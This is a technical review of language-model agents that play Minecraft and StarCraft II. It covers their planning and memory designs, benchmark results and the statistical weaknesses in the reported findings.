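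The environment placed extra ore near the character, which made these goals easier than in the ordinary game. Without the extra ore, XENON with the correct recipes obtained 24% of the iron items and no diamond or gold items. A planner that always gave the correct plan obtained 27% of the iron items and also no diamond or gold items. XENON's planning was therefore close to the best possible in this setting, and the main obstacle was the controller's inability to find ore.

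XENON also failed completely with redstone, a mineral that players use in machines, because of its controller, STEVE-1. The model's first guesses for the redstone items were entirely wrong, and the agent had never used redstone in a recipe, so it could not infer by analogy that they needed redstone. As a last resort, XENON tried to collect eight of every known resource, including gold, but STEVE-1 never collected more than seven pieces of gold in an episode. With Mineflayer instead, XENON learned five of the six redstone recipes.

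### MineEvolve: recording why an attempt failed

XENON learns very little from a single failure. The agent in *MineEvolve* (2026) also uses STEVE-1, but it records much more about each attempt and uses a language model to draw lessons from the records.

A component called the Monitor writes a record after every step of the plan. It notes whether the step succeeded, what changed in the inventory and the character's state, and what type of failure occurred. It also calculates a progress score:

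p = λ₁ · V/(ε₁ + V) + λ₂ · N/(ε₂ + N) + λ₃ · G

Here V is how much the character's position varied, N is the number of items gained or lost, and G is progress specific to the task, such as smelting. The λs are weights, and the fractions rise from 0 towards 1 as V and N grow. If the step has failed and p is below a threshold, the Monitor marks the agent as stuck. Because movement counts as progress, an agent that wanders far without finding anything could escape detection.

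The Inducer turns these records into skills and remedies. A skill comes from a series of successful steps and lists the conditions, the steps and a way to check the result. A remedy comes from repeated failures or getting stuck and states when the problem arises and what to do instead. Voyager's skill library, by comparison, held only programs that had passed its critic.

In one example, the agent tried to craft a tool in the character's inventory, where the crafting grid is too small for the recipe. The Inducer wrote a remedy telling the agent to make and place a crafting table first. When that worked, the Inducer stored the successful steps as a skill.

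The Curator rejects entries that the controller could not carry out, that contradict a trusted entry, or that are too vague, such as "try again". It also selects the relevant entries for each new plan, up to a fixed length. When the agent gets stuck, another component, the Adaptor, keeps the completed part of the plan and has the model rewrite the rest.

The developers tested the agent on 70 tasks with five models as planner. With GPT-5.5, it completed 54.9%, against 51.7% for Optimus-2, the best of the older agents. The gain came mostly from the harder tasks, which involve iron, redstone, diamonds and armor, where it scored 40.2% against 35.7%. With GLM-4.7, the overall lead shrank to 0.4 points.

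In *MineEvolve*'s ablation, the agent with Qwen3.5-Plus as planner completed 37.1% of the harder tasks when it had the Monitor's full records. It completed 30.0% when the model wrote free-form reflections on past attempts, and 27.1% when it received only a success or failure signal for each step. XENON could manage with such signals, probably because its code follows fixed rules, but a model needs details of what went wrong to write a useful lesson. *MineEvolve* also reports that remedies alone helped more than skills alone.

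Practice also raised the agent's success rate on hard tasks outside its practice set, from 25.1% with an empty store to 35.0% after 400 episodes, when the store held 143 skills and 191 remedies. Even with GPT-5.5, the success rate on diamond tasks was only 18.9%.

### EvolvingBrain: learning before the test

If an agent keeps learning during a test, its score is hard to interpret because it depends on the order of the tasks. *EvolvingBrain* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building the store from 90 training tasks and freezing it before testing on different tasks.

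Each model builds its own store of skills from its own attempts. After a failed attempt, the model looks for the main cause and writes a Trap Skill, which describes the problem, how to recover and what to avoid. It then restarts the task with this advice and revises the advice if the problem returns, for up to three rounds. It also searches successful attempts for wasted steps, then uses the improved attempts to write Plan Skills for whole tasks, Action Skills for short sequences and Domain Skills for general principles. During the test, the agent keeps notes on its progress and obstacles and looks up skills only when it needs them.

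Liu and colleagues give the example of making a piston, which requires iron. The character started with redstone and wood but no iron. Without stored skills, Kimi K3 worked out the recipe and made basic tools but found no iron. It kept rewording its search commands and teleporting to new places until it ran out of its 60 rounds.

With the skill store, the same model finished in 27 rounds. In round 11 it had dug down to bedrock, the unbreakable bottom layer of the world, without finding iron. It then retrieved a Trap Skill, based on ten attempts at nine training tasks, with advice to check whether its position and inventory were changing, to stop at bedrock and to word the search differently. It later found iron ore, lost all its redstone while teleporting to the surface, noticed the dropped item on the screen and picked it up again. The model had the recipe right from the start, so the stored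 knowledge corrected how it searched.

The main results are success rates on VAB-Minecraft, a benchmark that checks whether the agent ends up with the required item.

| Model | No stored skills | All skills except Trap Skills | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.7% | 70.9% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.8% | 75.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 74.6% | 78.8% |

Liu and colleagues report testing on 116 tasks with three runs each, but the percentages in the first and last columns fit 63 tasks much better. With 63 tasks, each percentage would come from 189 attempts, and a ten-point gain would be a little over twice its standard error, so the overall benefit is fairly secure. The extra two to four points from Trap Skills could be chance for any one model, but they appeared with all three models and again in DiscoveryWorld, a simulation of scientific research.

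The best level of detail depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest of the three, lost 6.6 points when it was given only the general principles. Kimi K3 lost 5.2 points when it had to read the detailed skills every time.

### Supplying the facts from outside

Researchers can also give the agent correct recipes from the start. Ghost in the Minecraft, a 2023 agent, used written game knowledge, including recipes from the Minecraft wiki. Its language model split each goal into smaller goals and then into standard actions such as mining and crafting, and it stored its experience in a text memory. It obtained a diamond in 67.5% of attempts, compared with about 20% for the best reinforcement-learning agents at the time. It also obtained every item in the Overworld, the game's main region, while all earlier agents together had obtained about 30% of them.

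In *VistaWise* (2025), Fu, Ren and colleagues took a similar approach with an agent that uses the mouse and keyboard. They turned online text about the game into a graph of items and their uses, and the software gives GPT-4o the part relevant to the task. A small image-recognition model, trained on 471 frames of video, locates objects on the screen. The agent obtained a diamond in 33% of 15 attempts, and Fu and colleagues report no crafting failures. Without the graph, it found no diamond in three attempts, compared with a success rate of one in three with the graph. Three attempts are far too few to measure the graph's effect.

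Written knowledge saves an agent hundreds of hours of trial and error, but it can go out of date, as it did with copper swords. Lee and colleagues simulated this by giving every agent a perfect set of recipes and then changing the game's rules. XENON revised its recipes and obtained far more of the goal items than the other agents, several of which could no longer make stone or iron pickaxes or anything that depended on them. An agent that started from written recipes and corrected them through play would save time and still adapt to rule changes.

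### MineExplorer: scoring exploration without the recipes

Scores on tasks like obtaining a diamond depend on both knowledge of Minecraft and the ability to explore. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *MineExplorer*. They started with 3,382 simple Minecraft tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 remove those that depend mainly on the game's peculiar rules, which left 1,497. A group of AI agents combined these into longer tasks of up to four steps, or "hops", and built a scene in the game for each. The instructions leave out some of the steps, so the player has to work out what to do first. People then reviewed the 1,039 resulting tasks and kept 813.

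Simple programs check each step, for example by testing whether an item is in the inventory or the character has entered an area. Each attempt lasts up to three minutes of game time. The table shows how often selected models completed the whole task.

| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 37.0% |
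| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% | 18.1% |

Some decline is inevitable because more steps give more chances to fail. But if Claude Opus 4.6 had completed each step 77.7% of the time, independently of the others, it would have finished about 36% of the four-hop tasks, three times its actual rate. The difficulty of working out the unstated steps probably explains much of the difference.

Claude Opus 4.6 also helped write and filter the tasks, and the reviewers judged the tasks by watching its attempts, so the benchmark may favor it somewhat. Ju and colleagues argue that the fixed checks and human review limit this bias. They did not test newer models such as Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the table probably understates what the best current models can do.

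Claude Opus 4.6 needed about seven seconds of game time on average for the tasks it completed, and playing longer rarely turned a failing attempt into a success. Human reviewers found that navigation was the most common cause of its failures, while misunderstanding the goal accounted for about 10%. Better recipes would not have prevented most of these failures.

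## TextStarCraft II: summarizing a fast game for a slow model

Unlike the Minecraft agents, a StarCraft II agent has an opponent, which builds an army while the agent decides. The game changes several times a second, but a large model can take a second or more to reply. Ma and colleagues built TextStarCraft II in 2023 to test whether a language model could still manage an economy and choose a strategy. Their method, Chain of Summarization, collects several observations and sends them to the model together, so the software calls the model far less often.

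### What the model sees and controls

TextStarCraft II uses python-sc2, a library that lets programs read the state of a match and issue orders. It gives the model six categories of text: resources and supply, its own units, its own buildings, work in progress, research, and any enemy units and buildings in view. The text is mostly counts. A sample from 15:27 on the game clock lists 16 enemy Roaches, a sturdy ground unit, without their positions.

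The model replies with macro commands for training units, constructing buildings, researching upgrades, and general actions such as scouting or attacking. Scripts decide where each building goes and which enemy each unit shoots at.

The agent plays Protoss, which has strong, expensive units, against Zerg, which relies on large numbers of cheaper ones. Protoss workers are called Probes, and the main building at each base is a Nexus. Pylons raise the supply limit and power other buildings.

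### Chain of Summarization

The software exchanges information with the game about 55 times every ten seconds. In an earlier version of the paper, Ma and colleagues estimated that a 21-minute game would take about 7,000 calls if the model responded at each of these steps. Chain of Summarization calls the model once every K steps and works in four stages.

The first stage shortens each raw observation o:

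ô = SSF(o)

The raw text has a line for every Protoss unit, building and upgrade, and most of these lines read zero. Single-frame summarization (SSF) drops the zero lines. A language model can do the summarizing, but Ma and colleagues mostly used fixed rules, which are faster.

The second stage combines K of the short summaries into an overview of the whole period, σ:

σ = SMF(ô₁, ô₂, …, ô_K)

In the third stage, the model reasons step by step about the overview and produces a written analysis, υ:

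υ = CoT(σ)

The chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt takes the model through six steps: an overview of the situation, an analysis of it, a plan, a guess at the enemy's strategy, recommendations and decisions. A single call covers both the second and third stages.

In the last stage, ordinary code extracts the commands:

(a₁, a₂, …, a_K) = Ex(υ)

The code searches the reply for text in the expected format and matches it to the most similar action on the allowed list. The matching has to be loose because the model varies its wording, writing "BUILD PROBE" in one log and "TRAIN PROBE" in another. The software queues the commands and takes one at each step while it collects the next K observations.

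K is probably about ten, because the method reduced the 7,000 calls to about 700. The sample replies contain only five decisions each, so some steps presumably pass without a new order.

Ma and colleagues write that the model could not plan strategically without Chain of Summarization, but they compare the versions with and without it only by calls and hours, not by win rate. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly that it saves time and money. It also needs a model that can handle long texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) ran out of space during its analysis and never reached the decisions, so the researchers used the 16,000-token version.

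### One decision from start to finish

In the paper's best example, five minutes into a game, the summaries listed an enemy Hatchery, Extractor, Spawning Pool and Roach Warren. Zerg players build the first three in almost every game, but the Roach Warren is more informative because it lets them produce Roaches.

The model predicted a possible early Roach attack. It recommended defensive buildings and more scouting, then gave two commands, "BUILD PHOTONCANNON" and "BUILD SHIELDBATTERY". A Photon Cannon shoots at attackers, and a Shield Battery restores the shields of nearby Protoss units. The code put both commands in the queue, and the scripts chose where to build. Ma and colleagues report that the Shield Battery was finished just before the attack and that the defenders held. A Photon Cannon requires a Forge, so that order would have failed if the agent had not yet built one.

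Other logs in the same paper show mistakes. At 00:46, the summary gave the total supply in use as 16, including 15 for workers. The model, which read the game entirely as text, misreported its army supply as 16. Its first decision was to build a Nexus, which costs 400 minerals, although it had only 105 and the prompt told it to avoid actions that were not yet possible.

At 15:28, the agent had 2,970 minerals and 4,884 gas unspent. The model described the economy as stable, with a good balance between the two, but an experienced player would see a serious failure to spend.

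These problems seem to have been common. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025) criticizes this design for repeating commands whose prerequisites are missing and for taking a fixed number of actions per step, which cannot keep up late in a game, when a player has far more to do. The paper presents a rival agent, but the logs support both criticisms.

The agent also gets less feedback on its mistakes than Voyager, which received chat messages naming the missing items. In their earlier version, Ma and colleagues list the lack of a feedback loop among the environment's limitations. The next summary may show that a building is still missing, but the model has to work out why.

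### Whether the game waits for the model

In the tests against the built-in AI, the game almost certainly waited while the commercial models replied. Ma and colleagues report that a game lasting 21 minutes on the game clock took about seven hours with Chain of Summarization, and estimate that it would have taken 70 hours without it. In the published algorithm, the game advances only after the new commands are in the queue.

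The hours are a rough estimate, since they do not match the 1.66 seconds that the researchers assume for each call. At that speed, 700 calls would take less than 20 minutes. But the delays in the final paper also suggest that the large models were too slow to play live. Ma and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per step for GPT-3.5, 2.3 for GPT-4 and 0.3 for Gemini Pro, while the game runs 55 steps every ten seconds, which allows about 0.18 seconds per step.

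The small models that the researchers trained needed only 0.06 to 0.10 seconds per step. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 1.8 billion parameters, played the matches against people in real time on home computers.

The commercial models' results on TextStarCraft II measure planning without time pressure, although Ma and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of real-time decisions. Later benchmarks with a live clock also test speed.

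### Results against the built-in AI

In the main test, each model played 20 games against the built-in AI at level 5 ("Harder"). Ma and colleagues also calculated four measures of how well each agent ran its economy. Three cover the game only until the agent first reaches the maximum supply of 200, while the technology rate covers the whole game.

The population block ratio (PBR) is the share of time the agent spent at its current supply limit, unable to train more units:

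PBR = time at the supply limit / game duration

A high value means that the agent built Pylons too late.

Average population utilization (APU) is the average share of the available supply in use, over N steps:

APU = (1/N) · Σ (supply used / supply limit)

Ma and colleagues treat a high APU as good, but an agent scores a perfect 1 while it is stuck at its population limit. The APU therefore partly rewards being stuck, which the PBR penalizes.

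The technology rate (TR) is the number of technologies and buildings the agent completed, divided by the number available. It describes the agent's style of play, not how well it plays.

The resource utilization ratio (RUR) is harder to interpret:

RUR = (total minerals + total gas used) / game duration

According to this formula, an agent that spends faster gets a higher value, but Ma and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of unspent resources. The published values fit their interpretation better than the formula. The highest, 30,356, is far more than any player could spend in a minute, and the typical values are close to the 7,877 minerals and gas combined that the agent had banked at 15:27 in the sample above. The values probably reflect unspent resources, but they are too unclear to support a conclusion.

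| Model | Wins in 20 | PBR | RUR | APU | TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 3.4% | 8,306 | 72% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | 11 | 7.8% | 7,875 | 76% | 45% |
| Gemini Pro | 5 | 3.2% | 9,284 | 66% | 36% |
| GLM4 | 4 | 3.3% | 3,131 | 66% | 29% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3 | 2.2% | 10,867 | 66% | 43% |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 9 | 4.2% | 12,276 | 72% | 32% |
| Qwen 1.8B, fine-tuned | 8 | 3.8% | 12,826 | 75% | 21% |
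| ChatGLM3 6B, fine-tuned | 3 | 5.3% | 30,356 | 65% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1 | 4.7% | 12,295 | 58% | 9% |

The two OpenAI models together won 23 of 40 games, and the other three commercial models won 12 of 60, a difference too large to be due to chance. Meta's Llama 2 70B, used without further training, could not produce usable commands.

Only the APU correlates closely with wins. The four models with an APU above 70% won 8 to 12 games each, and the five below 70% won 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 spent the most time at its supply limit but won more than half its games, while Claude 2.1 spent the least and won three. This suggests that a large army mattered more than avoiding short delays, at least against this opponent.

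### What a better prompt changed

Ma and colleagues also compared two prompts with GPT-3.5 at six difficulty levels. The simple prompt asks for an overview, the stage of the game, both sides' strategies and the key information. The detailed prompt asks for a fuller analysis, recommendations and decisions. The table gives the win rates.

| Prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
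|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87.5% | 66.7% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 50% | 8.3% |

The samples were small. In the earlier version, Ma and colleagues reported 21 wins in 25 games at level 4, 7 in 14 at level 5 and none in 12 at level 6 with the detailed prompt. The final paper's 8.3% win rate at level 6 is consistent with one win in 12. Still, the detailed prompt did better at every level, and the gap at levels 3 and 4 is very large.

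The researchers conclude that a model has to imitate the thinking of experienced players. They may be right, but some of the improvement probably came from the practical instructions in the detailed prompt. These were to choose K actions from a list, avoid actions that are not yet possible, and watch for chances to use Chrono Boost, an ability that speeds up production. The simple prompt, as published, doesn't even include a request for a decision. Testing a prompt with the instructions but without the long analysis would have separated the two effects.

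### Training small models on the best games

Running GPT-4 for every game was slow and expensive, so Ma and colleagues fine-tuned smaller open models, continuing their training on logs of GPT-3.5's games. To save computing power, they removed the written reasoning from the logs and kept only the inputs and final commands.

The smaller models learned to win, but their play was much less varied. They mostly built large numbers of Stalkers, a basic Protoss unit that can shoot ground and air targets. The two Qwen models still won 8 and 9 of their 20 games, close to GPT-3.5's 11.

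At level 5, an agent that skips the analysis and repeats one simple plan does nearly as well as one that writes out six steps, which weakens the case for the written reasoning. The researchers did not test a plain script that always builds Stalkers, so it is hard to know how much of any win rate comes from the model and how much from the scripts that control its units in combat.

A second experiment varied the training examples, and each resulting model played 100 games at level 5.

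| Games used for training | Wins in 100 |
|---|---|
| All games, won and lost | 28 |
| All won games | 48 |
| Won games, lowest quarter by APU | 29 |
| Won games, third quarter | 37 |
| Won games, second quarter | 39 |
| Won games, highest quarter by APU | 54 |

Removing the lost games raised the score by 20 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. The further rise from 48 to 54 could be chance. The quality of the training games clearly mattered, since the model trained on the top quarter won 25 more times than the model trained on the bottom quarter, from a similar number of games. The model trained on the top quarter did about as well as GPT-3.5, which had produced the training games.

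### Matches against people

The fine-tuned Qwen 1.8B played ten games against each of four human players from the game's Asian server, all of whom played Zerg. MMR is the rating the game uses to match players.

| Opponent | MMR | Agent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 5,918 | 0 of 10 |
| Grandmaster | 5,001 | 0 of 10 |
| Gold | 2,556 | 5 of 10 |
| New player | none | 10 of 10 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the agent was on par with a player in Gold, the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues. *Adaptive Command* (2025), by Ma, Xu and colleagues, repeats this claim in its introduction and uses Chain of Summarization in an assistant for human players.

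The agent played only one Gold player and won 5 of 10 games, so its true chance of beating that player could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Another Gold player might have done better or worse against an agent that mostly builds Stalkers. The four results show only that the agent was better than a beginner and much worse than a Grandmaster, a range that includes most players.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not play these matches, so the result also provides little evidence about them. The model that did play was fast partly because it did not write out its reasoning. The result does show that a model needing only 4 GB of graphics memory could run an economy in real time while scripts controlled the fighting.

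### What the models knew about StarCraft

Ma and colleagues suggest that the models could play because they learned about StarCraft II from their general training text. To test this, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard about five subjects: basic facts, how each race works, common strategies, build orders (the sequence in which a player constructs things early in the game), and ways to counter particular armies. Thirty players from the top two leagues graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4 also graded them.

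| Model | Average from players | Average from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.77 | 5.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| Claude 2 | 3.91 | 4.69 |
| Bard | 3.79 | 3.70 |

The players and GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order, but GPT-4 gave higher scores than the players did to itself and every other model except Bard. The order roughly matches the results in play, where the OpenAI models were also best. With so few models, this is weak evidence that knowledge explains the wins.

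An earlier check with build orders from StarCraft websites found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often overlooked supply limits and the tech tree, the rules about which buildings a player needs before others. The clearest examples come from Bard, which gave a Protoss build order that starts with a Gateway at 17 supply and adds a Pylon later. Protoss players start with a limit of 15 supply and need a Pylon to exceed it or to place a Gateway. The same build order includes a Robotics Bay but not the Robotics Facility it requires.

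These are game-knowledge hallucinations, and the better models also produced them. GPT-3.5 recommended Immortals against Archons because Immortals do extra damage to armored units, but Archons are not armored. Errors about the tech tree and supply also do the most harm during play, because a command with a missing prerequisite has no effect.

### Foresight compared with AlphaStar

Ma and colleagues' boldest claim is that their agent anticipates threats and adapts its army more rationally than AlphaStar, DeepMind's Grandmaster-level program, though they accept that AlphaStar controls its units far better.

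The paper supports this with screenshots. In one, AlphaStar, playing Zerg, had seen an enemy Oracle, a flying unit that hunts workers, but had not built anti-air defenses. In others, it kept producing units that were weak against the enemy's army. For comparison, the paper also shows the language-model agent building its Shield Battery in time and choosing suitable units.

The comparison between AlphaStar and the language-model agent is flawed because the researchers selected the examples, and even a very strong player makes some mistakes in a long game. Measuring foresight would require counting how often each agent prepared for a threat it had seen. The opponents also differed, since AlphaStar faced human players from the Master league, who look for weaknesses, whereas the language-model agent faced a mid-level script.

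Some of the favorable examples are also doubtful. In the earlier version, Ma and colleagues praise the agent for using Void Rays, which fly, against Roaches and Hydralisks, saying that neither can attack air units. But Hydralisks can, and Claude 2 recommended them for that purpose in the knowledge test.

In another example, the agent researched Psionic Storm to deal with a large ground army. Only High Templars can use that ability, and the agent trained them in about 7% of the 30 games the researchers analyzed, so the research was probably wasted in most games where the agent did it. The researchers also found that the agent preferred units that need little micromanagement, and they call its strategy monotonous compared with that of professionals.

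The agent's one advantage over AlphaStar is that its logs include reasons for its decisions. A reader can see that the Roach Warren led to the Shield Battery, or that the model mistook 15 workers for an army. These reasons help readers find errors, though the fine-tuned models' results suggest that the agent did not need them to win at this level.

All these results come from a single matchup, Protoss against Zerg, so they don't show how well the agent would play Terran, which depends more on micro. *Sc2arena And Starevolve* (2025) criticizes earlier StarCraft II benchmarks for leaving out races, actions and parts of the game's context.

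## StarCraft II agents after TextStarCraft II

TextStarCraft II covered one matchup, left the fighting to scripts, called the model hundreds of times per game and gave it little feedback on failed commands. Later projects addressed one or more of these limits, usually against the same built-in AI. Its difficulty names vary between papers, and "Very Hard" is level 6 for Ahn and colleagues but level 7 in *Sc2arena And Starevolve*, so only the level numbers are safe to compare.

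### Adaptive Command, and how strong level 6 is

In *Adaptive Command*, Ma and colleagues connected a language model to a conventional bot. The bot follows a behavior tree, a hand-written hierarchy of conditions and actions, and the model only adjusts the bot. For example, if a player asks for an army of flying units, the model suggests suitable ones. If the player agrees, the system changes the bot's settings.

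Twelve people each played six games as Zerg against a level 6 opponent, three games with the assistant and three without. The four novices won none of their 12 games alone and 5 of 12 with help. The four intermediate players won 7 games alone and 9 with help, a difference that could easily be chance, and the four experts won every game. The researchers did not test the bot without the model, so the novices may have gained mostly from the bot's automatic play.

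In the unaided games, intermediate players rated between 1,923 and 3,496, far below Grandmaster, beat the built-in AI at level 6 more than half the time. An agent that beats the AI at this level is therefore not necessarily strong by human standards.

### StarEvolve: checking commands and learning from wins

SC2Arena is a text environment that supports all three races and lets agents give orders to individual units. Each order names an action, the units that carry it out and, if needed, a target. The observation lists each unit after its nearest neighbor, to convey position, and merges all the mining workers into one entry. The win rate was 55% with both features and 47% without them, a difference well within the noise.

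StarEvolve, the agent built for this environment, splits each decision into two steps. A Planner writes commands in plain language, such as training a Stalker at a particular Gateway, and an Executor turns them into exact orders. A second model call checks the Planner's commands against a list of rules, and ordinary code checks the Executor's orders for bad syntax, missing targets and insufficient resources. Work that fails either check is sent back, for up to three rounds.

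In one example, the Planner proposed building a Stalker and a Zealot with only 175 minerals available. The checking model rejected the plan, calculating the cost as 275 minerals. It had mistakenly added the Stalker's gas cost to the mineral total, but the correct total of 225 was still more than the Planner had. The checking model also flagged that the plan didn't include a Pylon although supply was low.

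The checks did a great deal for a small model. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results against level 7, over 60 games for each version.

| Version | Win rate | Valid orders |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and checks | 55% | 48% |
| Checks only | 40% | 51% |
| Planner only | 37% | 19% |
| Neither | 2% | 21% |

The model is the same in every row, so the rise from one win to 33 came from the harness. Part of the rise came from human knowledge in the rules, such as when to build a Cybernetics Core or add more Gateways. One prompt includes a warning that the enemy will attack at 3:00. The model controls more than in TextStarCraft II, but scripts still send workers to gather resources and make units attack the weakest enemy.

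StarEvolve then improves by fine-tuning on won games. To choose the training examples, the software scores each action *a* at time *t* by what happened over the next 20 steps, about 30 seconds:

score(a) = Σₖ 0.95ᵏ · Σₘ (Vₘ(t + k) − Vₘ(t)), for k = 1 to 20

Each Vₘ is a measure such as the value of all units and buildings, the size of the army or the number of workers. The factor 0.95ᵏ gives later gains less weight. The software compares each score with others from the same stage of the game and keeps the higher-scoring actions. Scouting increases none of these measures, so the filter probably undervalues it.

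The final set held 2,396 examples from 72 won games. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate at level 7 from 55% to 73%, a gain of about twice its standard error. The model's share of valid orders rose from 48% to 85%. Training on won games without the score gave a win rate of only 42%, no better than no training. At least some of the examples seem to have come from games played by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that won 73% of its games at level 6 without this training, so the small model may have learned as much from a stronger player as from its own games.

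Playing Protoss against Zerg, as in TextStarCraft II, StarEvolve's fine-tuned agent won 17 of 20 games at level 6 and 19 of 20 at level 7. The paper compares these results with TextStarCraft II's win rates of 50% and 8%, but those came from the easier levels 5 and 6, so the comparison understates StarEvolve's lead. However, StarEvolve played all its games on Flat48, a small flat map without the ramps and choke points of tournament maps.

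SC2Arena also lets agents play each other and rates them by Elo. Every agent starts at 1,000, and a win over an equally rated opponent adds 16 points. The fine-tuned agent reached 1,211 as Terran but only 1,080 as Protoss and 1,096 as Zerg, gains over the starting rating equal to five and six such wins. Each pair of agents played five games per race, too few for a reliable ranking.

### Specialists under a planner

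HIMA, an agent by Ahn and colleagues, makes fewer model calls by planning three minutes at a time. It needs about 11 rounds of planning in a 20-minute game, compared with 636 calls for TextStarCraft II. Each round takes longer than a TextStarCraft II call, 22.5 seconds against 12.1, but the total planning time falls from over two hours to about four minutes.

The plans come from three small models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The researchers sorted records of professional games by army composition and trained one model to imitate each group. For Protoss, one group relied on Phoenixes and Colossi, another on Zealots and High Templars, and the third on Carriers and Void Rays.

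Each specialist proposes a sequence of commands and explains its reasons. GPT-4o-mini, as the "Strategic Planner", compares the proposals, resolves conflicts and writes the final sequence. If a command fails, the next prompt includes the cause, for example that a Carrier needs a Fleet Beacon. When more than ten enemy units appear, the planner discards the plan and asks the specialists for new proposals.

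Ahn and colleagues ran 50 games per level in all nine matchups, on one tournament map. The table shows six of the matchups.

| HIMA's race vs. opponent | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss vs. Zerg | 92% | 84% | 82% | 68% | 16% |
| Protoss vs. Protoss | 80% | 68% | 48% | 42% | 4% |
| Zerg vs. Terran | 84% | 12% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Zerg vs. Zerg | 50% | 12% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
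| Terran vs. Zerg | 32% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Terran vs. Terran | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same method won 82% of its games at level 7 in its best matchup and none in its worst. Ahn and colleagues attribute the weak Terran results to micro, which scripts handle and which matters most for Terran. The scripts therefore limit what good planning can achieve. Most projects report results for Protoss against Zerg, but a result in that matchup is weak evidence of performance in the other eight.

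HIMA also played TextStarCraft II's agent, with both sides as Protoss, and won all ten games. An agent with a true win rate below about 74% would win all ten less than one time in twenty, so HIMA was clearly stronger. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2025) describes an agent with a working memory that came between the two. It won 67% of its games at level 5 and 30% at level 6.

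An ablation compared four versions of HIMA in Protoss against Zerg games to find the source of its strength. The first three versions played 20 games per level, and the last played 50.

| Version | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, trained on TextStarCraft II's logs | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| One 7B model, trained on professional games | 75% | 25% | 15% |
| The same model with the planner | 80% | 35% | 20% |
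| Three specialists with the planner | 92% | 84% | 82% |

Better training data accounts for most of the gain at level 5, and the three specialists account for most of it at level 7. Specialists trained on games grouped by speed of development won 40% of their matches there, while those trained on games grouped by opening strategy won none. Two of the three successful Protoss specialists favor Carriers, which need little skilled control, so grouping by speed may have helped by producing armies that suit the scripts.

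The planner's model also made a large difference. With the same specialists at level 7, GPT-4o won 18 of 20 games as the planner and Qwen3-8B won 3. Changing the specialists' base model made almost no difference, since every candidate learned from the same games.

In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), StarWM-Agent proposes an action, a trained model predicts the resulting game state as text, and the agent revises the action if the prediction looks bad. This raised its win rate by 30, 15 and 30 percentage points at levels 5, 6 and 7. The agent did best when it also used a summary of the game's history, the idea behind Chain of Summarization.

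### Cutting the observation to save time

A shorter prompt also reduces delay. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents SEMA, an agent that deletes most of the observation before the model reads it.

The language model first reduces 105 attributes of the game, such as resources and unit counts, to 33. The software then looks at how much each remaining attribute changed since the last decision. For two attributes with changes Δᵢ and Δⱼ, it calculates the strength of their link:

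Φ = |ΔᵢΔⱼ| · ln(1 + |ΔᵢΔⱼ|)

The links form a network, and the software measures its structural entropy, which is high when the links spread evenly and low when a few attributes dominate:

H = −Σ (dᵥ/D) · log₂(dᵥ/D)

Here dᵥ is the total strength of attribute v's links, and D is the sum of all the dᵥ. The software removes each attribute in turn and measures how much the entropy changes, with a small correction for groups of related attributes. It then deletes up to ten of the attributes that matter least by this measure.

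Most of the saving must come from the model's initial selection, because it drops 72 attributes and the entropy step drops at most ten. Under the formula, an attribute that has not changed has no links, so the software may delete an important one, such as an enemy building the agent saw a minute ago.

SEMA also keeps notes between games. One agent finds the most similar earlier situation and reports the action taken then. Another writes a review of under 200 words after each game for use in the next.

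With Qwen3-Next-80B, SEMA used about 2,900 tokens per decision in full games, compared with roughly 15,000 for TextStarCraft II and 10,000 to 13,000 for HIMA. SEMA replied in 0.5 to 1 second. Without pruning, its reply time on one map rose from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds, and its win rate fell from 100% to 75%.

In full games, however, SEMA faced only level 1 and 2 opponents. It won 94% to 100% of its 50 games on each map and level, but GPT-3.5 with TextStarCraft II's detailed prompt had already won every game at levels 1 to 3, probably with the game waiting for its replies. The experiments support the claim that SEMA is fast, but these opponents are too weak to show how well it plays.

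### A fast model that acts and a slow model that plans

In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the game running while two models worked at different speeds. JEV, a model that picks one option from a list, chooses an action up to once a second and typically replies in 0.42 seconds. GPT-6 Astra revises the strategy about once per minute of game time. If Astra's reply is late, JEV continues with the old strategy.

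JEV alone failed because the software offered it only actions it could afford at that moment. A new base costs 400 minerals, and JEV kept spending on cheaper things, so the option to build one almost never appeared. Against level 2, it reached the 20-minute limit without expanding. In the full system, GPT-6's plan can reserve resources, and the software then hides lower-priority purchases until the agent has enough.

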